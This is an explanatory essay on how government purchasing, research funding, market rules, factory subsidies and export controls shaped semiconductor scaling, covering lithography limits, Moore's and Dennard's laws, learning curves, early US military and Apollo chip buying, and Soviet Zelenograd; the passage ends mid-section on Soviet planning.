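# Government funding and strategic rivalry in the history of semiconductor scaling

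## What scaling is, and how a government can affect it

Semiconductor scaling is the long-run rise in the number of transistors on a chip, together with the fall in the cost of each one. Chipmakers have sustained it for more than sixty years, mainly by making features smaller. Throughout that time, governments have bought chips, funded research, policed markets, helped pay for factories and kept the best machines away from rivals. It is less clear whether any of this changed the speed of scaling or only which companies and countries led it, partly because people use "scaling" and "government support" to mean several things each.

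### How a factory makes a chip

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. In the type that nearly all digital chips use, current runs through a short channel of silicon between two contacts. A third contact, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin insulating layer, and the voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a circuit whose transistors and connections are made together on one piece of semiconductor. Earlier manufacturers had to wire separate parts together.

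The factory, or "fab", builds these circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Workers coat the wafer with photoresist, a material that changes chemically under light. A lithography machine then works like a projector. According to ASML's *Lithography principles*, light passes through a mask that carries the pattern, optics shrink and focus that pattern onto the wafer, and the machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. A chemical developer washes away part of the resist, and the factory etches or treats the silicon underneath. After many layers, the factory tests the wafer and cuts it into chips.

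How small a feature the machine can print depends on its light and its optics:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, calls this the Rayleigh criterion. The wavelength is that of the light used, the numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, and k1 covers everything else about the process. Engineers can lower k1 by adjusting the process, but never below 0.25. Resolution is limited because a fine pattern scatters light at wide angles. According to the optics guide *Optical Lithography*, how closely lines can be spaced depends on how much of that scattered light gets through the lens. A shorter wavelength scatters less widely, and a larger aperture catches more of the scattered light.

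Putting the apertures from ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* into the formula, with k1 at its physical limit, gives these figures:

| Light | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 10 nm |
| EUV, "High NA" version | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 6 nm |

"Immersion" means that the light passes through a layer of water above the wafer. Without the water, the aperture could not exceed 1. The figures apply to dense lines printed in a single exposure. A chipmaker can print finer lines by exposing one layer in several passes, but every pass adds cost and another chance of error.

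A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and the leading edge is the most advanced node in volume production at a given time. Companies name nodes in nanometres, but the names no longer match any dimension on the chip. For example, ASML designed its High NA machines for the "2 nm" node and later ones, though by the formula those machines cannot print a dense line narrower than about 6 nanometres. A new node increases transistor density. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that making lines 30 percent narrower roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about one half.

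### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, based his forecast for chips on cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and the package over more of them. But a bigger circuit is also more likely to contain a defect, and past some size the wasted chips cost more than adding components saves. So at any time there is a number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at about 50 and found that it had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year". He expected this growth to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components per chip by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

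Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) separated the growth in complexity into its causes. Doubling every year, complexity should have grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 had come from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly wasting less of the chip's surface. That source was running out, and he thought it could add perhaps another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

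Later writers often merge the two statements. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, date the two-year doubling to 1965, and Goldberg and colleagues attribute an 18-month doubling to the 1965 article. The error matters when measuring a policy's effect, because over ten years the count grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every year, about 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months, and 32-fold if it doubles every two years.

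### Why smaller transistors were also faster and cooler

Packing more transistors onto a chip would have been of little use if the chip had overheated. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) at IBM proposed a way to avoid this. They would divide every length in a transistor, and every voltage applied to it, by the same number κ, and multiply the concentration of added atoms in the silicon by κ. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, while the transistor switches κ times faster and uses 1/κ² of the power. Because it also takes up 1/κ² of the area, the heat from each square millimetre does not change.

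With κ at 1.4, a typical step from one node to the next, a chipmaker got twice as many transistors in the same space, each 1.4 times as fast, for the same total power. Dennard's group checked the rule by building devices that differed by a factor of five. The measured curves nearly matched once rescaled, though the group admitted that the exactness of the match was partly luck. Chipmakers followed the rule only loosely. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) notes that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so chips of that period ran hotter than they would have under the rule.

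Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that one property of transistors does not scale down with size. A transistor never turns off completely, and how sharply its current falls as the gate voltage drops depends on temperature and hardly at all on size. Lowering the threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches, therefore increases leakage. The National Research Council (2011) put the lower limit for the threshold at 200 to 300 millivolts. Once chipmakers came near that limit, they could no longer cut the supply voltage much, so every increase in clock speed produced more heat, and Dennard's rule had stopped working by about 2005.

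### Three measures that can part company

Transistor density kept growing after Dennard's rule failed. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the performance of a single processor rose about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and only about twofold per decade afterward, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially. Designers had to use the extra transistors for several processors working in parallel, which helps only if programmers can split up the task. A history of scaling shows an abrupt halt in 2004 if it tracks clock speed, but not if it tracks density.

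Cost per transistor equals the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new node doubles density and raises the cost of a wafer by half, each transistor gets 25 percent cheaper. If the wafer cost also doubles, each transistor costs the same as before. Moving to larger wafers can also cut costs without increasing density. Goldberg and colleagues put that saving at about 30 percent per chip.

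Computing performance per dollar, which is what most buyers care about, depends on transistor density and cost per transistor, and also on chip design and software. It can improve even when density and cost per transistor stay the same, if a designer arranges the same transistors better for a particular calculation. A subsidy or a ban may therefore affect one of these three measures without affecting the others.

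### The learning curve

Costs also fall within a single generation as a factory gains practice, mostly because fewer of its chips come out defective. The usual formula goes back to T. P. Wright's work on aircraft production in the 1930s:

C(n) = C(1) n^(-b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b sets how fast producers learn. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(-b). If cost falls 25 percent per doubling, 2^(-b) is 0.75 and b is about 0.415. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $75, the fourth about $56 and the eighth about $42. After ten doublings, at unit 1,024, the cost is under $6.

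The 25 percent figure is a reasonable approximation for chips. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery 2011) reports John Tilton's estimate of 20 to 30 percent for early semiconductor devices. Bown and Wang report that Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found 20 percent for memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Goldberg and colleagues estimate about 22 percent from recent data on foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs.

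The curve gives a rough estimate of how much a government's orders lower the cost of chips. Suppose that a government has bought half of all the chips ever made and that private demand would have been the same without it. Without those orders, cumulative output would be half as large and costs would be a third higher (1/0.75). If the government's share of cumulative output fell to a tenth over the next decade, costs without its orders would be only 4 to 5 percent higher.

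When output grows at a steady exponential rate, however, a cost that falls with output also falls steadily with time, so we cannot easily tell from the data which one explains the decline. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on cumulative output, across many technologies, and found that their errors were highly correlated. Buying more chips speeds up the decline if practice drives it, but mostly just yields more chips if costs fall because research advances year by year whatever the volume. The calculation above assumes that practice causes the entire decline, so it probably gives an upper bound on the effect of lost practice alone.

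### Five routes of public influence

Buying chips is the oldest way for a government to affect scaling. Government purchases move producers down the learning curve sooner, and they can also work like a prize. Mowery argues that the prospect of large military contracts led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on a product that met military needs. Purchases have the most effect when the government is a large share of the market, as the US government was in the early 1960s.

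Funding research shifts the curve itself. A better process lowers cost at every level of output, and a new light source changes the wavelength in the resolution formula, which practice with the old machine cannot do. Economists who study energy technology therefore separate the effects of research from those of practice. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) recommends modelling learning by doing and learning by research separately where research budgets and production move differently over time, as they often have in the chip industry.

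Market rules cost the treasury little and are easy to overlook. Antitrust law can force a dominant company to license its patents, and trade law can shut out cheap imports or open a foreign market. American military buyers also required a second source, meaning that a supplier had to ensure another manufacturer could produce an identical part. To do this, the supplier had to share designs and some of its know-how. Such rules determine how many firms can learn from each other's experience.

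Subsidies for factories come as grants, tax credits, cheap loans or state shareholdings. Bown and Wang put the cost of a leading-edge fab at around $20 billion, so even a large grant usually covers only part of it. A subsidy by itself just shifts cost from the owner to the taxpayer. Production costs fall only if the subsidy leads to better technology or to more output, and so to more learning. Goldberg and colleagues find that much of this learning crosses borders through shared customers, suppliers and partnerships, so one country's subsidy can lower costs in another.

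A government can close those channels to deny technology to rivals. Export controls forbid the sale of listed chips, machines or software to particular countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. They can be very effective, since Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. In the resolution formula, a country that can neither buy nor build EUV machines is limited to a wavelength of 193 nanometres. But controls need cooperation between governments, because if one refuses to sell and the others do not, the buyer goes elsewhere.

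### Four claims that people run together

"The government built the chip industry" can mean that public money started scaling, that it set the pace, that it kept scaling going when it would otherwise have stalled, or that it determined where the factories and the leading firms ended up. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often present proof of one as proof of another.

The claim that government started scaling concerns a few years around 1960. Testing it requires asking whether private customers would have paid the early prices and, if so, how much later the industry would have started. Mowery judges that government mattered most in this early phase, as do Goldberg and colleagues.

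A policy can bring scaling forward without making it faster. Suppose the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and a policy moves the whole curve forward by two years. Every later chip then has twice as many transistors as it would have had at that date, but the doubling time is still two years. Showing that government set the pace would require evidence that the doubling time itself changed with policy. Industry is another possible source of the pace. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that Moore used the law as a business tool, and that he and his associates set up the industry's technology roadmaps to fix the direction and timing of innovation. On this account, the pace came largely from companies holding each other to a timetable.

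The claim that government kept scaling going means that, at some point, the known methods were running out, private firms would not have paid for the next one on their own, and public money made it possible. This claim has become more plausible over time, as each doubling takes more research than the last. It is also easy to overstate, because a public programme that helped to find a solution may only have sped up its discovery.

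Governments most often want to change where scaling happens, and evidence about this is the easiest to collect because factory locations are known. People still confuse location with pace. CSIS's *Moore's Law and Its Practical Implications*, a 2022 briefing from a Washington think tank, argues for federal support to secure "U.S. participation in Moore's Law". This is an argument about location, since transistor counts could keep doubling on schedule in Taiwan without any American factory taking part. Location and pace are linked, however, because chip firms learn from neighbours, suppliers and shared pools of skilled workers. Bown and Wang warn that spreading production over more countries as insurance against war or disaster may lead to smaller plants and thinner clusters, and so raise the cost of every chip.

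## 1945–1968: chips for missiles and spacecraft

AT&T, the American telephone company, funded the research that produced the transistor. It expected long-distance traffic to need huge numbers of relays and repeaters, and in the 1930s Mervin Kelly of Bell Labs, its research arm, started a programme in solid-state physics to find something better. The programme produced a working transistor in late 1947. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper on the government's role in microelectronics, reports that historians found no evidence of military demand behind the invention. The telephone system was large enough to justify the expense.

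Publicly funded research was not far behind, though. Physicists had learned a good deal about germanium, the material of the first transistors, from wartime radar research, and after 1945 the Army Signal Corps kept funding germanium research at Purdue University. Mowery retells a story from June 1948, when Bell Labs showed the transistor privately to military researchers. William Shockley, one of its inventors, asked Harold Zahl of the Signal Corps whether the Purdue group had already found the same effect. They had not, but Zahl thought they were about six months away. If he was right, an Army-funded laboratory would have had a transistor roughly a year after Bell Labs did.

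### How the transistor spread

Bell Labs worried that the armed forces would classify the transistor, so it told them about it only a week before the public announcement. But the armed forces wanted the technology to spread. In September 1951 Bell Labs held a symposium for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. A second symposium in 1952 taught production methods to firms that had paid $25,000 for a licence. Bell staff called the two thick volumes from this symposium "the Bible", although much of the advice was soon obsolete because it concerned an early type of transistor.

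AT&T also had legal reasons to keep licence fees low. The Department of Justice had brought an antitrust suit against it in 1949, and high fees would have drawn attention to its market power. *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises* (Ran, 2007) quotes an AT&T vice president who gave a different reason at the time: if the transistor was as important as the company thought, "we couldn't keep it to ourselves". A consent decree settled the suit in 1956. AT&T agreed to stay within telecommunications, and it licensed its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates, asking for access to the licensees' patents in return.

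The decree made it cheap to enter the industry and kept the company with the strongest patents from selling chips on the open market. This probably mattered more for what came later than for the first wave of new firms, which the decree cannot explain, since Bell had already been selling licences for years and Texas Instruments had brought out the first silicon transistor in 1954.

### Paying for production

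Making transistors in quantity took much trial and error, and military money went first to that problem. By 1953 the Department of Defense was funding pilot production lines at AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, Sylvania and RCA. It also helped pay for a large transistor plant in Pennsylvania owned by Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm. In 1956 the Signal Corps committed another $14 million to improving transistor production at twelve firms, in a year when the entire American semiconductor industry shipped $90 million worth of devices. The government paid for the engineering, and the firms paid for equipment and floor space.

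The armed services also bought semiconductors. In 1952, faulty vacuum tubes were making 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment work badly, so a more reliable part was very valuable to the Navy. The government's share of semiconductor purchases rose from 38 percent in 1955 to a peak of 48 percent in 1960. Slomovic cites Commerce Department data showing that military buyers paid about twice as much per device as private buyers in the middle and late 1950s.

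Research contracts and purchase orders mostly went to different companies. In 1959, according to figures that Ran takes from Mowery and Richard Nelson, Western Electric and eight established makers of vacuum tubes received 78 percent of the government's research money but made only 37 percent of semiconductor sales. New firms made the other 63 percent of sales, and 69 percent of sales to the military. European defence ministries, by contrast, mostly bought from their established suppliers.

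Military demand helped establish silicon as a transistor material. In 1954 a silicon transistor cost $23.95 and a germanium one $3.56, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Few private customers had reason to pay nearly seven times as much, but the military needed silicon in missiles and radar because it worked at temperatures too high for germanium. Silicon also grows a good insulating oxide on its surface, which turned out to be essential for integrated circuits, though the military had been paying for heat resistance. Silicon devices did not outsell germanium ones until 1966.

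### The services' own miniaturisation programmes

Military electronics kept growing more complicated. The B-58 bomber of the late 1950s had twelve times as many active electronic components as the wartime B-17, according to the 1965 Air Force Systems Command report *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*. Adding parts quickly reduces reliability. If each part has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving a mission and the system needs all of them, a system of 1,000 parts has a 37 percent chance of surviving, and a system of 5,000 parts has less than a 1 percent chance. Every soldered joint between parts can fail too. Better transistors helped, but designers kept adding more of them.

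Each service looked for its own solution. The Navy and the National Bureau of Standards spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on Tinkertoy, a mechanised production line that stacked small wafers of parts into a module with a vacuum tube on top. The line worked, but by then the transistor was making the tube obsolete. The Army Signal Corps then spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963, mostly at RCA, on the Micromodule, which had a similar stacked design but used transistors. Other Army and Navy groups worked on thin films, depositing resistors and capacitors on an inactive base and then attaching separate transistors.

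The Air Force wanted a more radical approach, which it called molecular electronics. A single block of solid material would perform the function of a whole circuit, with no parts corresponding to individual transistors or resistors. When the Air Force put the idea to industry in 1957, only Westinghouse showed much interest. Many scientists and the Pentagon's own advisory group on electron tubes objected to the plan because it rested on "abstract" requirements instead of established science. The Air Force went ahead with emergency funds in April 1959, and within a year Westinghouse was demonstrating a phonograph with a molecular amplifier.

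None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit. Tinkertoy and the Micromodule packed separate parts more tightly but still had to join them. Thin films could supply only some of a circuit's components. Molecular electronics tried to eliminate components altogether. The successful approach kept the ordinary components but made them all from one piece of semiconductor. G. W. A. Dummer, a British radar engineer, had described such a block at a conference in Washington in 1952, years before anyone built one.

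Air Force Systems Command claimed the integrated circuit as the first practical product of molecular electronics. This overstates the Air Force's role, because its contract with Texas Instruments came after the invention. The programmes also did little for the companies that carried them out. Ran reports that Mowery and Nelson suggested the work may have helped put RCA and Westinghouse behind when integrated circuits arrived. Elektronik (1970) reported that Westinghouse never made a profit on integrated circuits and stopped producing them in 1969.

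### Kilby and Noyce

Jack Kilby, an engineer at Texas Instruments, realized that resistors and capacitors could be made from semiconductor material, like transistors. On August 28, 1958, he demonstrated a working circuit whose parts were all semiconductors, and two weeks later he had one on a single bar of germanium. He did this without government research money, but his employer was thinking about military customers. Slomovic, following the economist Richard Levin, writes that Texas Instruments apparently had only the military in mind. Mowery thinks the company saw the commercial potential from the start, and mentions a small computer it built as a demonstration. The computer that Texas Instruments showed around the country in October 1961 was an Air Force project, so it is weak evidence of commercial plans.

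Kilby had wired his circuits by hand, which was impractical for mass production. Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor, a young Californian company, found a practical solution in 1959. His colleague Jean Hoerni had developed the planar process, which leaves a protective layer of silicon oxide on top of the transistor. Noyce realised that because the oxide is an insulator, a factory could lay metal strips across it to connect the transistors underneath. Fairchild's team had its first working circuit in May 1960 and began selling a product line, Micrologic, in March 1961. Air Force Systems Command conceded that Fairchild had done this without government support, but thought the activity around its own contracts had encouraged the company.

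Those contracts helped turn Kilby's device into a product. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to design silicon circuits that performed specific functions and then paid for a pilot production line. The 1961 demonstration let audiences compare two versions of the same computer, one with integrated circuits and one with ordinary components. According to the Air Force, companies that had only been watching then began to spend their own money on the technology.

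### The Apollo guidance computer

Eldon Hall of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed guidance computers for the Navy's Polaris missile and then for the Apollo spacecraft. In 1959 the Navy agreed to buy him 64 of Kilby's integrated circuits at $1,000 each, but Texas Instruments did not finish delivering them until 1962, too late for Polaris. After a visit from a Fairchild engineer in early 1962, Hall told a colleague to "buy large quantities of those things and see if they are real", according to *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019), a history by a curator at the Computer History Museum. Fairchild delivered 100 chips within days, at $43.50 each.

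Hall's team found that the chips would make the Apollo computer two and a half times faster, as well as much smaller and lighter. NASA approved the change in 1962. Rival computer makers protested, correctly, that nobody had shown integrated circuits to be reliable. In response, NASA had MIT test the chips heavily and inspect the factories that made them. Hall also decided to build all of the computer's logic from a single type of chip, a simple gate with three transistors and four resistors. This wasted some of the circuitry, but his team could learn something about all the chips from each one they tested.

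Orders soon exceeded what Fairchild could make. A 20-hour furnace step damaged the silicon, and most of the chips were defective. A technician named Ed Porter suggested growing a layer of silicon on the wafer instead, a technique that transistor makers had recently developed. The share of good chips rose more than 25-fold. This is the kind of improvement that the learning curve describes, and it happened because a large customer was waiting for the chips.

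Laws writes that the Apollo computer used 60 percent of American chip production in 1963, but this often-repeated figure is hard to reconcile with his other numbers. NASA's contractors bought nearly 200,000 chips for the first version of the computer at an average of $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total. The industry shipped $16 million worth of chips in 1963. Even if all the Apollo chips had arrived that year, they would have made up only 25 to 38 percent of the total by value. Through 1964, they accounted for about a tenth of government spending on chips. Apollo probably helped the industry less through the volume of its orders than by showing other buyers that NASA trusted the new technology with astronauts' lives.

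### Minuteman II, and IBM's refusal

In 1962 the Air Force wanted to extend the range of its Minuteman nuclear missile without reducing its payload or reliability. It could either develop a new rocket motor, which would be expensive, or make the guidance electronics lighter. Autonetics, the division of North American Aviation that built the guidance system, considered thin films, Micromodules and integrated circuits, and recommended integrated circuits. The Air Force agreed, and Minuteman II became the first major weapon to rely on them. A guidance computer built with the new chips passed its first flight test two years later.

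Missiles also brought repeat orders because the Air Force needed a guidance computer for each one. In April 1965 a division of North American Aviation ordered $16 million worth of integrated circuits, according to BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965). That order was as large as all American chip shipments in 1963.

Private buyers were slower to adopt integrated circuits. In 1960 IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, but it decided against using integrated circuits in System/360, the family of computers on which it was staking its future. The decision shows how uncertain the technology looked to the private customer with the most to gain from it. The first commercial computer to use integrated circuits came from a start-up, Scientific Data Systems, in 1964. According to History of Computer Communications, IBM did not ship one until 1969.

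Other computer makers were quicker to adopt chips. Burroughs alone planned to buy 20 million from Fairchild for a new series of mainframes, about twenty times as many as the whole Apollo computer programme used. By then the leading chipmakers had little interest in Apollo's exacting orders. Philco, a transistor maker that Ford had bought in 1961, took over most of the chip production for the second version of the Apollo computer.

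### Who bought the first chips

The best-known figures on early chip sales come from the economist John Tilton, and Slomovic reprints them. The government column covers sales to the Department of Defense, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA, the Federal Aviation Agency and NASA, and the private column covers all other sales.

| Year | Government share | Government ($ million) | Private ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
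|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 | 312 |

Tilton estimated the government's share for the first three years, and the later figures are also uncertain. Mowery also prints a series in which the government's share of the $79 million market in 1965 was 55 percent, not 72 percent. Private buyers spent either $22 million or about $36 million that year.

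Government purchases of chips rose every year, but private demand grew faster, from almost nothing in 1963 to nearly $200 million in 1968. The government's share of the market therefore fell, and the military's share kept shrinking for decades.

### How fast prices fell

Histories usually give the average price of a chip as $50 in 1962 and $2.33 in 1968. Figures from the time roughly agree. Fairchild charged Hall $43.50 in early 1962. Electronics World (1965) put the average at $20 in 1963 and forecast $1 by 1970. At a constant percentage rate of decline, the price would have been about $2.35 in 1968. The 1962 and 1968 prices are therefore believable, but those for the years between are less certain.

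A fall from $50 to $2.33 over six years is an average decline of 40 percent a year. If prices fell steadily at that rate, dividing the dollar value of each year's shipments by that year's price gives the number of chips shipped. The last column does the same calculation for private customers' spending.

| Year | Price | Chips shipped (millions) | Cumulative total (millions) | Cumulative private purchases (millions) |
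|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1963 | $30.00 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 1964 | $18.00 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.37 |
| 1965 | $10.80 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| 1966 | $6.50 | 22.9 | 33.1 | 13.2 |
| 1967 | $3.90 | 58.7 | 91.8 | 46.7 |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 133.9 | 225.7 | 131.2 |

Cumulative output grew about 2,800-fold between 1962 and 1968, or roughly 11.5 doublings, while the price fell by a factor of 21.5. The price therefore fell 23 to 24 percent with each doubling (21.5^(1/11.5) ≈ 1.31), which is within Tilton's range of 20 to 30 percent for early semiconductors.

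The mix of buyers also changed, which makes the learning effect look larger than it was. If the military paid twice as much as private customers for chips, as it had for transistors, the average price would have dropped by almost 40 percent just because private customers bought most of the chips in 1968. With that adjustment, each doubling cut the price by about 20 percent. But chips could do more in 1968 than in 1962, so the price of a given amount of circuitry fell faster than the price of a chip.

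### How long private buyers would have taken

By the end of 1964 the industry had shipped about 2.9 million chips, nearly all of them to the government. According to the figures in the table, private customers alone had bought that many by January 1966. Using Mowery's lower government share for 1965 moves the date to the autumn of 1965, and counting dollars instead of chips moves it to the middle of 1966. The simplest estimate is therefore that government orders put the industry 9 to 18 months ahead of where private demand alone would have.

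The true gap was almost certainly longer, because the estimate assumes that private customers would have bought the same number of chips without the government. Those customers were paying prices that government orders had brought down. They spent only $1 million on chips in 1963, when the average price was around $30, and $6 million in 1964, when it was around $18. If the price had stayed near $50, they might not have placed even those few orders, and without orders nothing would have pushed the price down. They would also have had no evidence from the Apollo and Minuteman computers that the chips were reliable.

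It is unclear how much longer integrated circuits would have taken to catch on without military orders, though a delay of several years seems plausible. A permanent failure seems implausible, because chipmakers could have broken the deadlock themselves by selling below cost in the hope of larger orders later. They were willing to cut prices. Electronics (1964) was already asking in May of that year whether a price war had begun. Computer makers would also have wanted smaller and more reliable circuits whatever the Air Force did.

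The head start also mattered less over time. If the government's purchases are removed from the cumulative total at the end of 1964 and private purchases are left unchanged, the learning curve implies prices 2.2 times as high. The same calculation for 1968 implies prices only 23 percent higher, a gap that the industry was then closing in about five months. The same caveat applies, since private purchases would not really have stayed the same. But the pattern fits a policy that brought scaling forward, and there is little sign that the policy permanently made scaling faster.

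### Second sourcing

The military required a second source for the chips in its missiles, in case the original supplier had production problems or went out of business. The second supplier had to be an American company whose chips matched the originals electrically and functionally.

Splitting an order between two factories raises production costs. If each makes half of the chips and they share nothing, each is one doubling of output behind a single producer, which puts its costs about 30 percent higher on the learning curve above. Sharing know-how reduces this penalty and lets rivals learn from each other's mistakes. But new suppliers took time to become reliable. When Hall looked for extra suppliers in late 1962, he placed orders with Motorola, Signetics, Texas Instruments, Transitron and Westinghouse, and only Transitron delivered on schedule.

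Companies did not always resent the second-source rule. A small firm could reassure customers about a new chip by getting a large, established company to make it too. It could also act as the second source for another firm's chip and live on the income while it looked for its own customers. Fairchild licensed Micrologic to Philco in 1964 and collected royalties on Apollo chips that it no longer wanted to make. Mowery argues that second sourcing and the AT&T decree produced a crowded industry in which many firms tried different approaches and the weaker ones quickly failed, which was useful when nobody knew which approach would succeed.

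### Did procurement decide the matter?

In 1965, General Bernard Schriever, commander of Air Force Systems Command, attributed the birth and growth of integrated circuits to Pentagon policy, his own command's management and a spirited response from industry. His command had an interest in claiming credit, and he was wrong about the circuits' origin, but his claim about their growth has better support. The government was practically the only customer for the first two years, paid high prices, and made progress payments that kept cash coming in while suppliers were still learning. Military engineers also reported in detail on how the chips performed, which helped the factories improve them.

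Researchers at MIT came to a very different conclusion in a 1977 study of how defence spending had influenced civilian electronics. Slomovic quotes their finding that "substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors" had come directly from defence-sponsored projects. Companies and individuals had made nearly all the big advances without government research money. Defence-funded research had also produced far fewer patents than commercial research, and a much smaller share of its patents had found commercial use.

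The history of the transistor, the planar process and the integrated circuit supports this finding. But the finding is about where inventions came from, and is little evidence of whether anyone would have bought them. Kilby needed no Air Force contract to build his first circuit, but Texas Instruments had good reason to let him try because it expected the military to buy the result. The word "directly" also excludes, for example, wartime work on germanium and the money that went into production after an invention had been made.

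Levin takes a position between the two. He judges that, compared with its contribution to farming or aviation, public policy's contribution to microelectronics was "modest, but nevertheless of considerable significance". He puts purchasing first among the policies that mattered, together with support for research and production engineering. He also thinks the armed services spent well in this period because they would use the products themselves and so knew what they needed. This let them drop a favourite approach when a better one appeared, as the Air Force did when it chose integrated circuits for Minuteman.

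Levin also credits the Air Force's exacting requirements with advancing the technology. They did improve reliability and reduce weight, but they did much less to increase the number of transistors on a chip. When NASA's contractors settled the design of the second Apollo computer in July 1965, its standard logic chip had six transistors. Three months earlier, Moore had published an estimate that chips with about 50 components had the lowest cost per component. Once spacecraft builders had proved that a part was safe, they had a strong reason not to change it. The customers who would want denser chips every year were mostly computer makers.

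## 1960–1991: state-funded chipmaking in the Soviet Union and Western Europe

The Soviet Union needed small, reliable electronics for its missiles and spacecraft as much as the United States did. Britain, France and West Germany also put public money into electronics. None of the four ever led semiconductor scaling, so public money and military rivalry were not enough to produce a leader.

### Zelenograd

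Soviet engineers began only a few years behind. A research institute called Pulsar started work on planar silicon devices in 1959–60, and a factory in Riga was supplying germanium integrated circuits by 1962, according to Malashevich and Malashevich's *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*. Alexander Shokin, who ran the State Committee on Electronic Technology, wanted to bring the whole field together in one place. Research institutes there would develop chips and the materials and machines for making them, test them in pilot plants next door, and then hand them over to mass-production factories around the country.

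Shokin needed the support of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. In May 1962 he arranged for Khrushchev to visit a Leningrad design bureau, where the staff showed him a small control computer and a tiny radio. On August 8 the party and the government issued a decree creating the centre in a half-built settlement outside Moscow, which took the name Zelenograd the following year. By early 1971 the centre employed 12,800 people. Five years later it had 39 enterprises in several cities and almost 80,000 employees.

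Filipp Staros, the head of the Leningrad bureau, was an American engineer whose real name was Alfred Sarant. In *The American connection to Soviet microelectronics*, Kuchment identified him and a colleague as two Americans who had disappeared during the Rosenberg spy case. Some later writers credited the pair with founding the Soviet chip industry. Malashevich and Malashevich reject this because Shokin was already planning the centre and Staros, briefly its deputy director, hardly ever went there. His bureau did help, however, and one institute director recalled that its designs for coating equipment had saved him two or three years.

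### The decision to copy

Around the time of the decree, Boris Malin, a leading Soviet semiconductor expert, came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51 in his luggage. It was one of the first integrated circuits sold in the United States. As CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) retells the story, Shokin examined the chip under a microscope and told his engineers to copy it.

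Copying was a reasonable choice for a country starting late. It didn't have to pay for dead ends like the US Air Force's molecular electronics, and it knew in advance that the designs worked. In 1967 the Soviet government extended the policy to computers and adopted the design of IBM's System/360, partly because it hoped to run IBM's large stock of programs.

Copying was still difficult because Soviet materials and machines differed from American ones, so engineers had to adapt each design to their own factories. According to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987), they took longer to copy the System/360 than IBM had taken to develop it. The CIA also thought that the policy of copying guaranteed a lag of more than three years in chips, because Soviet engineers needed at least that long to adapt an American circuit and start pilot production.

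In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, Gates (1985) sent out an American government paper that traced most Soviet chips to Western originals. The Soviet KR580IK80A, for example, was a modified Intel 8080A microprocessor, and its makers worked Intel's part number into its name. The paper predicted that copying would soon become much slower because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections on each chip, work out how they fitted together, and master increasingly complex production steps.

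### Ministries, quotas and a military customer

Shokin became minister of the electronics industry in 1965, and his factories worked to an annual plan that set what each would make and what supplies it would get. Managers earned rewards by meeting monthly quotas, so they preferred long runs of the same product. They had little say over the institutes that designed new ones. The CIA found that American managers spent much of their time learning what customers wanted, while Soviet managers spent theirs trying to secure materials, equipment and labour.

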